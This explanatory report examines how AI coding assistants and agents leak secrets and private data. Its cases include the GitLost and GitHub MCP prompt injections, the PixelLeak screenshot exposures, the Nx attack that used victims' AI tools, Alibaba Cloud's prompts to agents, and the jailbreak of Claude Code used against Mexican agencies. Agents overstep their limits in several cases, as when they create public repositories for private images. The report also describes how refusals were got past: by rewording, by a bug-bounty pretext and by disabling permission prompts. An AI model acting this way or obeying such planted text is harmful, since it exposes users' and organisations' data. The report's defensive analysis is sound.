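Companies can search the training data for secrets and remove them. This works best for keys with a fixed format. On average, 99% of the strings that Huang and colleagues' search patterns found were of the intended type, although the researchers could not measure how many secrets the patterns missed. Names and addresses are much harder to recognise. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) found that removing personal data from training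 sets reduces leaks but does not eliminate them. Before training, a company only has to run the search and accept that it may remove some useful text by mistake. If it finds the problem afterwards, it has to train the model again from scratch.

Removing duplicates is probably the easiest measure, since it needs no judgement about what is sensitive. It does not protect a key that appears in only one file. Catal and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from their data, but their models still memorised parts of it. However, training went through the data six times, which has much the same effect as keeping six copies.

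Huang and colleagues tested optional output filters, which require no retraining and block suggestions that match public code. CodeWhisperer's filter made no difference. Copilot's filter cut the number of plausible secrets from 2,702 to 1,396, and the share of them found on GitHub fell from about 7% to 5%. Because the total also shrank, the number of secrets confirmed on GitHub fell from 200 to roughly 70. This is a considerable improvement, although the researchers call it small and 70 is still too many.

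A filter made specifically for secrets would probably work better. But it would have to check every answer, and Huang and colleagues warn that the extra computing adds up over time. It would also do little to protect birth dates, because programs contain many harmless dates. People who download a model and run it themselves can leave the filter out.

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Huang and colleagues called it promising in 2023 but wrote that nobody had yet applied it to language models with billions of parameters. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) has since applied the idea to sensitive data in code models. The company must first find the secret and keep a copy for the procedure. It must also check that the removal worked, but *Unmasking the Secret Code* warns that if a test fails to draw out a secret, a different prompt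 may still succeed.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not require anyone to identify the sensitive passages. It limits how much any single training sample can change the model. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in only one sample. M is the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

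Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose a model trained without a certain programmer's file would give her correct birth date in 1 of 1,000 attempts. Leaving δ aside, adding her file can raise this to at most 1.1 in 1,000 if ε is 0.1, and to 2.7 in 1,000 if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the formula no longer sets any limit.

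Even an ε of 10 is useful for protecting a random key. A model trained without the file containing the key has practically no chance of producing it, and that remains true even if training on the file makes the chance about 22,000 times higher, the most this ε allows. The remaining risk comes from δ, which Catal and colleagues set to 1 divided by the number of training samples, or 1 in 10,000 for a set of 10,000 samples.

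Differential privacy protects a secret less if the secret appears more than once in the training data. If the same key appears in ten samples, the multiplier becomes e^(10ε), so an ε of 1 protects that key no better than an ε of 10 protects a key that appears once. Companies that use differential privacy therefore still need to remove duplicates.

The training software achieves this protection by capping the change that each sample can make to the model, adding random noise to the combined change and keeping a running total of the privacy lost. Too much noise can make the model perform worse. Catal and colleagues measured this effect with six code models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They trained each one without differential privacy and with an ε of 0.1, 1 and 10. Then they gave the models the first half of each of 3,000 snippets from the training data and checked whether the models produced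 the second half.

Differential privacy substantially reduced memorisation for every type of snippet. The models became slightly worse at predicting text, but they wrote code about as well as before and sometimes better. Training time and energy use did not change significantly.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers fine-tuned existing models on only 1,346 Python files from 25 repositories. Using differential privacy during fine-tuning cannot remove what a model memorised earlier from billions of lines of public code. The study did not test differential privacy in that earlier training, where it could require far more resources.

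### Which companies train on users' code

Catal and colleagues note that more than 80% of GitHub contributions go to private repositories, which most code models have not trained on. Companies that build these models have an obvious interest in such code, and one way to get it is from their users' sessions, which can also contain secrets.

*Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) compares the privacy terms of five coding assistants, using documents from mid-2025 and a scorecard of 14 criteria in three groups. A legal expert and a data protection officer set the weight of each group: 42.5% for technical safeguards, 32.5% for data governance and legal compliance, and 25% for transparency and user control.

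| Assistant | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 89.25 |
| Anthropic Claude | 81.88 |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.75 |
| Amazon Q Developer | 72.38 |
| OpenAI's GPT models | 68.00 |

The scores are based on what companies promise in their documents, not on how their systems behave, and only two experts set the weights, so small differences mean little. Two individual findings are more useful than the ranking. Four of the five companies relied on users to keep secrets out of their prompts and did not filter them out. Four of the five also trained on code from people with free or consumer accounts unless they opted out, while Anthropic asked for permission first.

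That exception did not last, because Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would also train on chats and coding sessions from consumer accounts, including Claude Code, unless users turned the setting off. GitHub took the same opt-out approach in its March 2026 terms. The scorecard describes Google's, Amazon's and OpenAI's terms as of mid-2025, which may have changed since.

AL-Maamari found that business contracts often rule out training on customer data, and some also promise not to store prompts or answers. An employee who uses a personal account for work does not get these protections, and the employer may never learn that its code has become training data.

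## GitLost: a public message that made GitHub's agent publish private files

Private code can also leak from a coding agent's context, even if no model ever trained on it. The security company Noma Security published a proof of concept in July 2026. *GitLost*, by Noma's Sasi Levi, describes how the company's researchers posted an issue in a public GitHub repository and got GitHub's own AI agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment.

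The agent was part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that connects a coding agent to GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running tasks when something happens in a repository. A team describes a job in plain English, such as sorting new bug reports, and the agent does it each time the chosen event occurs. The agent can run on Copilot, Claude or Codex. The product was still in preview when Noma published its findings.

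### How the private file became public

Noma's workflow started whenever someone, or an automated rule, assigned an issue. It allowed the agent to read the issue's title and text, to read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and to post a comment in reply. The data then moved in four steps:

1. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer, and it contained instructions for the agent.
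2. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent followed the instructions and fetched the README, the file that introduces a project, from one public and one private repository.
4. The agent posted the contents of both files as a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read them.

According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the instructions also named a third repository, which was public and had no README to copy. Levi writes that other ways of starting the workflow worked just as well.

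The agent could expose the private file only because it had permission both to read private repositories and to post in public. The file would have stayed within the organisation if the agent could post only inside private repositories, and the agent would have had nothing private to post if it could read only public ones. Because it had both permissions, an attacker with no access to the private repository could write text that determined what the agent copied from it to a public page.

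By default, the agent's tools for reading GitHub can open only the current repository and public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. To give the agent access to any other private repository, the owner of a workflow must add a personal access token, a key that carries chosen permissions. The owner can limit the token to selected repositories or extend it to all repositories. Choosing all of them is less work because nobody has to update the token when the team starts a new project, and this convenience probably explains some of the excessive access.

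### The safeguards that were in place

Copilot refused the planted instruction when the researchers gave it on its own, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). Levi kept trying variations until a small change in wording got past the refusal. Noma says the model then treated the instruction as part of the job it was already doing. The demonstration shows that this guardrail could fail, but not how often it would fail against an attacker with only one try.

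GitHub had safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, assumes that an agent will try to read things it should not and will misuse the channels it has. It mentions public comments as a way for a manipulated agent to leak secrets. GitHub therefore kept access keys away from the agent, placed a firewall between the agent and the internet, and held back everything the agent tried to write until a series of checks had finished. The checks let through only the types of action that the workflow allows, limit their number, and remove secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.

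These measures are sensible, but they do little against a leak like GitLost. The workflow allowed comments, so the agent could post the private data in one. An ordinary README contains no key for a filter to recognise. The firewall could not help because the data left through GitHub itself.

Another safeguard might have stopped the attack at the start. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), since March 2026 the agent has by default received only "approved" content in public repositories, meaning content that comes from the repository's owners, members and collaborators or that a maintainer has endorsed. An issue from a stranger would not qualify. It is unclear whether this filter was active in Noma's test, or whether the researchers posted the issue from an outsider's account.

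Many teams will have reason to loosen the filter anyway, because an agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read them. For this job, *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, suggests a lower setting that admits regular contributors but still shuts out accounts with no history. By mid-June 2026, the page already warned that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The software labelled data from private repositories and tracked where it went, but did not yet stop it from reaching a public place. GitHub Next promised to add such a control.

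### What Noma demonstrated

Noma attacked its own repositories, so no real organisation lost anything. The only private file made public was the README of a test project. The permissions suggest that in a company, the same kind of token would usually let an agent read the rest of a repository too, including source code and any passwords or customer records that developers had left in it. Noma's test did not involve such data.

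The number of organisations at risk is also unknown. GitHub has not disclosed how many organisations use the product, as Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. Levi writes that the attacker needed "no coding skills, access, or credentials", which is true apart from a free GitHub account. But the attack worked only if the organisation had a workflow that responded to issues from outsiders, a token for its private repositories, permission for the agent to comment in public, and a filter setting that let the issue through.

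Some evidence suggests that attackers are interested in this route. Microsoft (2026), GitHub's parent company, observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories and then examined a comparable product, Anthropic's Claude Code Action. Microsoft's researchers found that the product's file-reading tool could reach an access key that the protections on another tool would have hidden. Anthropic fixed this after Microsoft reported it. A month before GitLost, Microsoft advised treating a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and also has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a channel to the outside. Noma's workflow fits that description.

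### GitHub's response

Noma informed GitHub before publishing. Shortly afterwards, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not answered questions from the technology site The Register. Noma had proposed that the documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added the warning. Forkast, a less established news site, later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had issued no security advisory, public statement or CVE (the standard public identifier for a software flaw).

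Press reports disagreed about what kind of problem this was. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents it as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights blames a misconfigured agent. GitHub treated it as a configuration problem, consistent with its rules for outside researchers, which list injection through issues as a known risk. The agent could read the private repository only because the owner had added a token.

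However, an owner who adds a token so that an agent can work across several projects has not decided to make those projects public. GitHub allowed one workflow to combine private access, public input and public output, and knew that its software could not yet stop the resulting leak. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who argues that a private repository was always an organisational boundary rather than a security one, and that it held only while every reader was a human employee. This overstates the case a little, since GitHub does enforce who can open a private repository. But that check does not control what authorised readers do with the contents afterwards, and companies have so far relied on employees' judgment to prevent misuse.

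GitHub made the product generally available on 28 October 2026 with more ways to isolate agents. Rojas mentions enclaves, closed environments meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. A team can also require a person to approve each write, and an automated check looks for threats in proposed changes. The standard protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). A team can therefore probably prevent a leak like GitLost today if it sets up each workflow carefully.

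### The lethal trifecta

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, by the software developer Simon Willison, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of permissions behind GitLost: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get it to read their text can try to make it send them the data. In GitLost, the data came from the private repository, the instructions were in the public issue, and the comment made the data public.

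Willison was writing about an earlier demonstration, from May 2025. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs had found a similar weakness in GitHub's MCP server, as BeyondMachines reported in *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools. GitHub's server uses it to let an agent read issues and files and propose changes.

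The two researchers placed a malicious issue in a public repository. The user then asked Claude to look at the repository's issues, which is a normal request. Claude read the planted text, used the user's access to look through their other repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) in the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private repositories and personal information about the user. Like GitLost, this was a proof of concept.

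Willison had worried that users would create the trifecta by accident, for example by connecting one tool that reads private files and another that reads messages from strangers. GitHub's server contained all three elements in one package. He admitted he did not know the best fix and advised users to be very careful.

### Why the pattern returned after a year

GitHub responded to the problem during that year, but mostly by closing one route at a time. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan for access keys in data going to and from public repositories. This removes one of the most damaging things an agent can leak, but it would not have caught the repository names in the Invariant demonstration or the README in GitLost, because neither looks like a key.

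In October 2025 the researcher Mayraz disclosed CamoLeak, an attack on Copilot Chat. Planted instructions could make Copilot collect private source code and keys and send them out hidden in image requests. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*, GitHub blocked this route by stopping Copilot Chat from displaying images. The word "hackers" in that headline is misleading, because the article describes a researcher's demonstration. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) likewise classifies CamoLeak as an "AI Incident", partly because of its potential for harm. Counting real leaks from such lists therefore requires checking whether each entry had a victim.

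The more basic reason is that all three elements are useful. GitHub (2026) promoted the June preview with praise from an executive at the car retailer Carvana for changes that span several repositories. An agent can make such changes only if it can read those repositories. An agent that handles bug reports has to read text from strangers, and it has to post somewhere to answer them. Removing any of these abilities makes the product safer but less useful. GitHub now warns on the project's page about agents that combine private data with untrusted content.

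Noma compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a website and the site runs them. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the commands and the visitor's data to the database separately. A reader quoted by InfoQ points out that this solution does not work here because a bug report is supposed to influence what the agent does. If a stranger asks for a broken link to be repaired, the agent should repair it, so it cannot ignore every request in an issue. It has to judge which requests are acceptable, and attackers can mislead that judgment.

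Agents have also become more independent since the Invariant demonstration, in which a user started the work and could have noticed Claude opening unrelated repositories. In GitLost, the workflow started automatically and nobody had to approve the comment. Someone could still have found and deleted it, but only after it was public.

### PixelLeak: internal images made public without an attacker

A larger exposure came to light in September 2026, and it involved no planted instructions. In *PixelLeak*, the security company Glow reports finding more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations. Unlike GitLost, this exposure involved real companies and, in some cases, their customers' data.

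The cases began when a developer made a routine request for a coding agent to change how a program looked and attach screenshots so that colleagues could review the result. GitHub's official service for adding images to a pull request works only in a web browser, but coding agents work by typing commands. Many agents got around this by putting the images in a public repository and linking to them from the private review.

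Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, on a private test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the repository was private and that reviewers would see broken images if it stored the screenshots there. It did not treat the screenshots themselves as private, however, and created a new public repository for them. This single laboratory run shows how such a leak can happen, but not how often agents make the same choice.

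Some of the images were sensitive. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen published a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, screenshots and recordings showed the system for moving money, including a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved instructions for posting publicly as a reusable "skill". They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features months before release.

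About a third of the organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow writes that at several large organisations the agents found the tool themselves. But people can run gitshot too, so developers may have decided to publish some of the 13,000 images.

Companies were unlikely to notice the images. In 93% of cases, they were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, outside the part of GitHub their employer monitors. Software that searches for leaked passwords usually reads text and misses passwords in images. The manufacturer's billing records were still online when Glow contacted the company.

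Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, notes that Glow did not name the organisations, which makes the findings hard for others to check. Glow also sells security software for companies that use AI. The total counts images rather than people or secrets, and many of the images probably showed only harmless material, such as an unfinished menu. However, Glow believes more organisations are affected than it found.

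### Manipulation and access

| | GitHub MCP demonstration | GitLost | PixelLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date published | May 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| What started the agent | A user's request to look at issues | An automated rule assigning an issue | A developer's request for screenshots |
| Instructions from an attacker | In a public issue | In a public issue | None |
| Way out | Public pull request | Public comment | Public repository |
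| What became public | Names of private repositories and personal information | One private README | More than 13,000 internal images |
| Real organisations affected | None | None | More than 300 |

In these cases, access alone led to far more confirmed exposure than manipulation did. PixelLeak needed only two parts of the trifecta, private data and a way to publish it, and the developer's own request triggered the leak. Willison's rule is therefore a good test of whether an outsider can steal data through an agent, but an agent that passes can still leak data by mistake.

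We cannot tell from these numbers how the two risks compare in general. Researchers who demonstrate an attack deliberately expose as little as possible, so one README is not evidence of how much a criminal would take. Glow could count the images because they were still public, but thefts of private files are harder to count because a thief has no reason to announce them. Most of the agents in PixelLeak also published whatever happened to be on the screen, whereas an attacker would ask specifically for passwords or customer records.

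Training a model to recognise planted instructions, or hiding strangers' comments from it, could have stopped GitLost but not PixelLeak, where every instruction came from an authorised user. Limiting where an agent can send private data, whatever the reason, would address both. The limit also has to cover the developer's laptop and personal accounts, because GitHub's checks on Agentic Workflows apply only to agents running in that product, and the agent that published the billing records was running on an employee's own machine.

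## Prompts sent to agents on users' own machines: the Nx package and Alibaba Cloud

A coding agent on a developer's computer can also receive instructions from software the developer installs or online services they use. In August 2025, thieves added malicious code to Nx, a popular package for building large software projects, and used victims' AI tools to look for files worth stealing. In December 2026, a developer reported that the Chinese cloud computing company Alibaba Cloud was sending AI agents prompts that requested information about their users' computers.

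### The theft through Nx

Developers install Nx about six million times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that the team's GitHub repository automatically checked the title of each proposed change. The check handled titles unsafely, so an outsider could put commands in a title and GitHub's servers would run them. The attackers used this flaw to steal the key Nx used to publish its packages, without needing to manipulate a language model.

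The attackers used the key to publish tampered versions of Nx and several related packages. Installing one started a script that collected GitHub and npm keys and other secrets from the computer. According to *s1ngularity* (2025), an early report by the cloud security company Wiz, the attackers were also looking for cryptocurrency wallets. The script then tried to get Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q to find more files, and uploaded the results to a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. The attackers could download the data from there without running a server that investigators might trace.

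The Nx team detected the attack because the packages lacked a provenance signature, a record that a package came from the project's official build process. npm still let people install packages without one. The dates below come from Strumpflohner, Wiz and a timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 August | The attackers published the tampered versions, which stayed on npm for four hours. npm cancelled Nx's publishing keys. |
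| 27 August | Nx published a warning. It then found that its extension for a popular code editor had been installing the tampered versions automatically. |
| 28 August | The attackers began using stolen GitHub keys to make victims' private repositories public. |
| 29–30 August | GitHub cancelled most of the stolen keys. |
| 31 August | Two compromised accounts began publishing more than 500 repositories that belonged to one organisation. |

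Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measures the damage in the most detail. The first wave exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, including at least one GitHub key for each. Researchers confirmed that more than 2,000 different secrets were genuine. In the second wave, the attackers used at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organisations, to publish more than 6,700 private repositories. These contained thousands more working passwords and keys.

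GitHub might have prevented much of the second wave by cancelling the stolen keys sooner. It had removed the repositories of stolen secrets by 27 August, so it could have identified most of the affected accounts. But almost 90% of the stolen GitHub keys still worked on the morning of 28 August, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. About 5% still worked after GitHub cancelled keys in bulk.

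Unlike GitLost, the Nx attack received a CVE number. *CVE-2025-10894*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates its severity 9.6 out of 10. Nx has since stopped using a long-lived key to publish packages and now requires a person to approve each release.

### How much the AI tools added

The AI step caused only a small part of the harm, although news coverage emphasized it. Wiz found that the AI tools led to data theft in under a quarter of cases. The attackers obtained about 20,000 files this way, but they contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

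That is less than 5% of the 2,000 secrets confirmed in the first wave. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Wiz had data on only a little over 1,000 of the 1,700 users. If the count of secrets found through AI covers only those users and the 2,000 covers all 1,700, the share would still be below 10%. The number of secrets is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a single cloud key can give access to a company's entire customer database. Most of the secrets found through AI were keys for AI services and cloud platforms.

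The second wave did not need the AI step either. The attackers needed GitHub keys to publish the private repositories, and the script had collected those keys with ordinary code.

The AI step often failed for mundane reasons. Only about half of the victims had one of the three AI tools installed. Some tools had no valid login or had run out of paid credit. Others searched only the Nx package's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz suggests that AI gave the attackers flexibility and a chance of evading security software, which may not recognise a plain-English request as malicious. But the method could fail at many more points than an ordinary file search.

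### Which assistants refused

Claude refused in almost a quarter of the runs that Wiz examined. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because by default it could open only files in the current project folder.

The assistants that refused did so even though the attackers had removed several of the usual obstacles. The attackers' script started the assistants itself, with settings meant to turn off permission prompts, and delivered its request as if the user had typed it. Because the request did not come from untrusted content such as web pages or issues, it was not strictly a prompt injection, and a filter for such content would not have caught it. The request was also fairly mild, since the assistant only had to list where certain files were and the script then stole them.

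The attackers used three versions of the prompt. One described the search as authorised security testing, and Wiz found that this made the models refuse more often. The description probably drew attention to a purpose that would have been unclear in a plain request for a list of files.

GitGuardian studied 366 computers on which the script had tried to use AI tools and found that only 95 (26%) produced the requested list. It attributes many of the failures to refusals, some of which mentioned password theft. But if the tools on these computers refused as often as Claude did in Wiz's sample, refusals would account for only about 90 of the 271 failures. The rest would come from missing logins, restricted folders and similar problems.

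The assistants that refused kept some files from the attackers, but they could not protect the keys that the malicious script had taken by itself. The script was already running with the user's permissions, so it could also have searched for those files without AI.

In a more recent open challenge, described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some posing as administrators or claiming an emergency, and none got the file. This suggests that a well-trained model with a few lines of security instructions can resist many amateur attacks.

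The test had limits, however. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to answer emails, so most participants got no feedback to help them improve their attempts. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it suspicious of other emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval had it process each email separately. A criminal, by contrast, would send one carefully prepared message to an assistant that had no reason to expect an attack.

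Other models still follow planted instructions. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the Alibaba Cloud case, mentions a security-testing system called ARTEX. Its model carried out a command planted in the results of its tools, even though the system explicitly marked those results as untrusted.

### Alibaba Cloud's request for local data

A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX discovered Alibaba Cloud's prompts. On the night before 1 December 2026, the developer's AI agent had been using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour to look up storage, databases and bills. Several of the services then stopped giving normal answers, and the agent instead received about 7,000 characters of English text with instructions for it.

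According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud requested:

- the user's login name on the computer and the email address attached to the user's code changes
- the computer's public internet address and, for a rented cloud machine, its provider, region and identification number
- the name of the agent and the model behind it
- the address of the project's code repository
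- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools.

The developer's queries required none of this. The login name and email address are personal data, and an agent's instructions can reveal a company's unpublished plans or internal rules. Alibaba Cloud told the agent to look in settings where developers often keep passwords. It did not ask for the passwords, but an agent could have sent some by mistake.

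Cornelißen writes that the text also pressured the agent with a warning of rejection if it did not comply and an offer of access to further requests if it did. Training an agent to finish its task can lead it to accept such an offer, especially when the demand looks like another technical step.

The developer sent no data, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. No exposure has been confirmed, but only Alibaba Cloud could establish how much data was exposed, and it has not disclosed whether it received any. Because the developer made the decision, the case does not show whether the agent would have refused by itself.

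It is fairly certain that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's own systems. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the server's certificate, which proves who operates a website, was valid. The developer also found no sign that anyone had altered the traffic on the way. The text appeared only when a request was labelled as coming from the official tool. These checks come from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed the practice.

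### The company's explanation

Alibaba Cloud responded on 2 December through its customer service account on the social network Weibo. It described the prompts as a defence against abuse, triggered by a user's frequent calls through an AI agent. It said it wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use and would use the information only for security. It also said it would take such measures in future only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer use prompts to do so. It has not published a security notice or confirmed that the change is complete.

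The aim is legitimate, since cloud companies do have to deal with automated abuse, but the explanation does not fit all the facts. In the developer's tests, a single request triggered the prompt, and according to Cornelißen the request did not need an access key. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left the developer's setup marked as suspicious, but nobody has confirmed this.

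The origin of the text is also unclear. About 40 minutes before the developer's problems began, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger published a nearly identical text, which Kettle had received from a different website while testing its security with an AI tool. Alibaba Cloud would have had very little time to copy the text from Kettle's article, so the two texts may have a common source, but there is no evidence for this yet.

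Alibaba Cloud already had a more open way to recognise agents. Its documentation page *AI Mode* describes a setting that labels each request as coming from an AI agent. Users switch it on themselves and get answers that are easier for an agent to process. A malicious user would leave it off, so it cannot replace abuse detection. But the company could have slowed or blocked suspicious requests without asking for anything from the user's computer.

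Other defenders use planted prompts. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) describes deceptive text that sends attacking agents towards decoys and dead ends. In tests, the text reduced successful attacks by up to 91%. This is easier to justify than what Alibaba Cloud did, because it wastes an intruder's time rather than taking data from a customer's computer.

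A few months earlier, Anthropic had given a similar justification for hidden checks in Claude Code. According to the Chinese report *工信部首次定调：Claude Code危害严重* (陈, 2026), a Reddit user revealed in June 2026 that the tool checked the computer's time zone and connection settings for links to China and hid a mark in its requests to Anthropic. A member of the Claude Code team confirmed the practice, called it an experiment against unauthorised resale and the copying of Anthropic's models, and said the company was removing it. China's industry ministry called it a backdoor, and Alibaba told its staff to uninstall Anthropic's products. Five months later, Alibaba Cloud was requesting far more information from its customers' agents.

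### Intent, consent and the chance of noticing

| | Nx | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prompt | Thieves | The company providing the service |
| Stated or apparent purpose | Stealing secrets | Detecting abuse |
| How it reached the agent | A script started the agent and posed as the user | In the reply to the agent's own request |
| What the agent had to do | List files worth stealing | Send details about the user, computer and task |
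| Confirmed exposure through AI | Fewer than 100 working secrets | None |

The Nx attackers wanted keys that would open other people's accounts, and used them within two days. Alibaba Cloud, by contrast, had a plausible reason to identify unusual traffic, and nobody has shown that it meant to harm its customers. The method is unsafe whatever the sender's intent, because an agent that obeys such a request from a cloud provider may also obey a criminal who imitates one.

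The two cases are more alike on consent. People who installed Nx agreed to run its code, but not to a search of their private files. Alibaba Cloud's customers had agreed to send it queries, and the company may have lawful grounds for collecting some data to prevent abuse. But it sent its request to the agent, which cannot consent for the user. If it had shown the same questions to the developer, the developer could have refused or asked why the company needed the answers.

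Victims of the Nx attack had little chance of noticing the search, which ran in the background during a normal installation. Afterwards, they might have found an unfamiliar public repository on their GitHub account. CIRCL's *MAL-2025-41440*, a copy of the security warning, notes that GitHub may have deleted this repository before its owner saw it. Deleting it limited the leak but also removed the clearest sign of it. Employers were even less likely to notice, because many of the traces were in employees' accounts, outside company records. Wiz notified more than 50 major organisations, most of which had not known they were affected.

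The developer in the Alibaba Cloud case noticed because the queries stopped working. If an agent had complied and regained access, its user might have seen only a completed task. A firewall that allowed connections to Alibaba Cloud would not have helped, since the return address was on the company's own domain. An agent that asks for permission before reading its settings or uploading data would warn the user, provided the user reads the request. Otherwise the evidence would be in the agent's logs. Cornelißen advises developers whose agents use cloud services to search their logs dating from late November onwards.

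## The theft of Mexican government records with Claude Code

One of the largest reported thefts with a code generator began in Mexico in December 2025. According to the Israeli company Gambit Security, someone jailbroke Claude Code, used it against at least nine government bodies and took about 150 gigabytes of data. The target was government records about the public, whereas the Nx thieves and Alibaba Cloud wanted data from people who were using AI tools.

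Gambit's researchers were searching online for traces of recent attacks when they found publicly accessible files that included long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Gambit announced the case in *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), a blog post from late February, and published a technical report in April. Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) names most of the agencies and gives their replies.

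### The records and the commands

Gambit lists 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations, 3.6 million records of property owners and another 2.28 million property records. It also lists 295 civil records, such as births and marriages, but this number is so much smaller than the others that Gambit may have left out a unit. SOCRadar, another security company, also lists health information, employees' passwords and details of domestic violence victims. For most taxpayers in the files, the main risk is fraud, but a leaked address could put a domestic violence victim in physical danger.

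Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million records probably include companies, duplicates or people who have died. If the attacker took nothing but tax records, 150 gigabytes would allow about 770 bytes for each, which is enough for a name, an address and a tax number but not much more. The files may have been compressed, or Gambit may have counted every record the attacker could reach, including some the attacker didn't copy.

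The attacker seems to have mainly wanted identities. Thomson Reuters reports that the attacker also used Claude to try to get the private keys behind Mexico's electronic signature. Gambit suspects the attacker planned to create fraudulent identities, but Bloomberg wrote in February that it was unclear what, if anything, the attacker had done with the data.

According to Gambit's April report, Claude Code ran 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts, or about five per prompt. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...* adds that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mainly to read what Claude had collected. A 17,550-line program sent stolen data to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. The attacker then gave those reports to Claude.

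Accounts differ on how long the activity lasted, how many organizations were affected and how many people were responsible. Bloomberg wrote that it lasted roughly a month, while Live Science gives two and a half months. Logs that another security company recovered start on 27 December 2025, and Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government Records* (2026) puts the end in mid-February, so about seven weeks is most likely. Gambit counts nine government bodies, but *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) counts ten and a financial institution. Gambit's February post blames a small group of people, whereas later reports describe a single attacker.

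### How the refusals gave way

According to Bloomberg, Claude at first warned the attacker about signs of malicious intent instead of complying. The attacker claimed to be looking for flaws under a bug bounty programme. When the attacker wanted to hide traces of the work, Claude still objected that legitimate testers document what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed set of prepared instructions, which it followed. Gambit estimates that getting past the guardrails took about 40 minutes.

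Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that Claude still questioned whether the work was legitimate after that, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to write certain tools. Anthropic also said that Claude occasionally refused during the campaign. The refusals and questions may have slowed the attacker, but nobody has estimated by how much.

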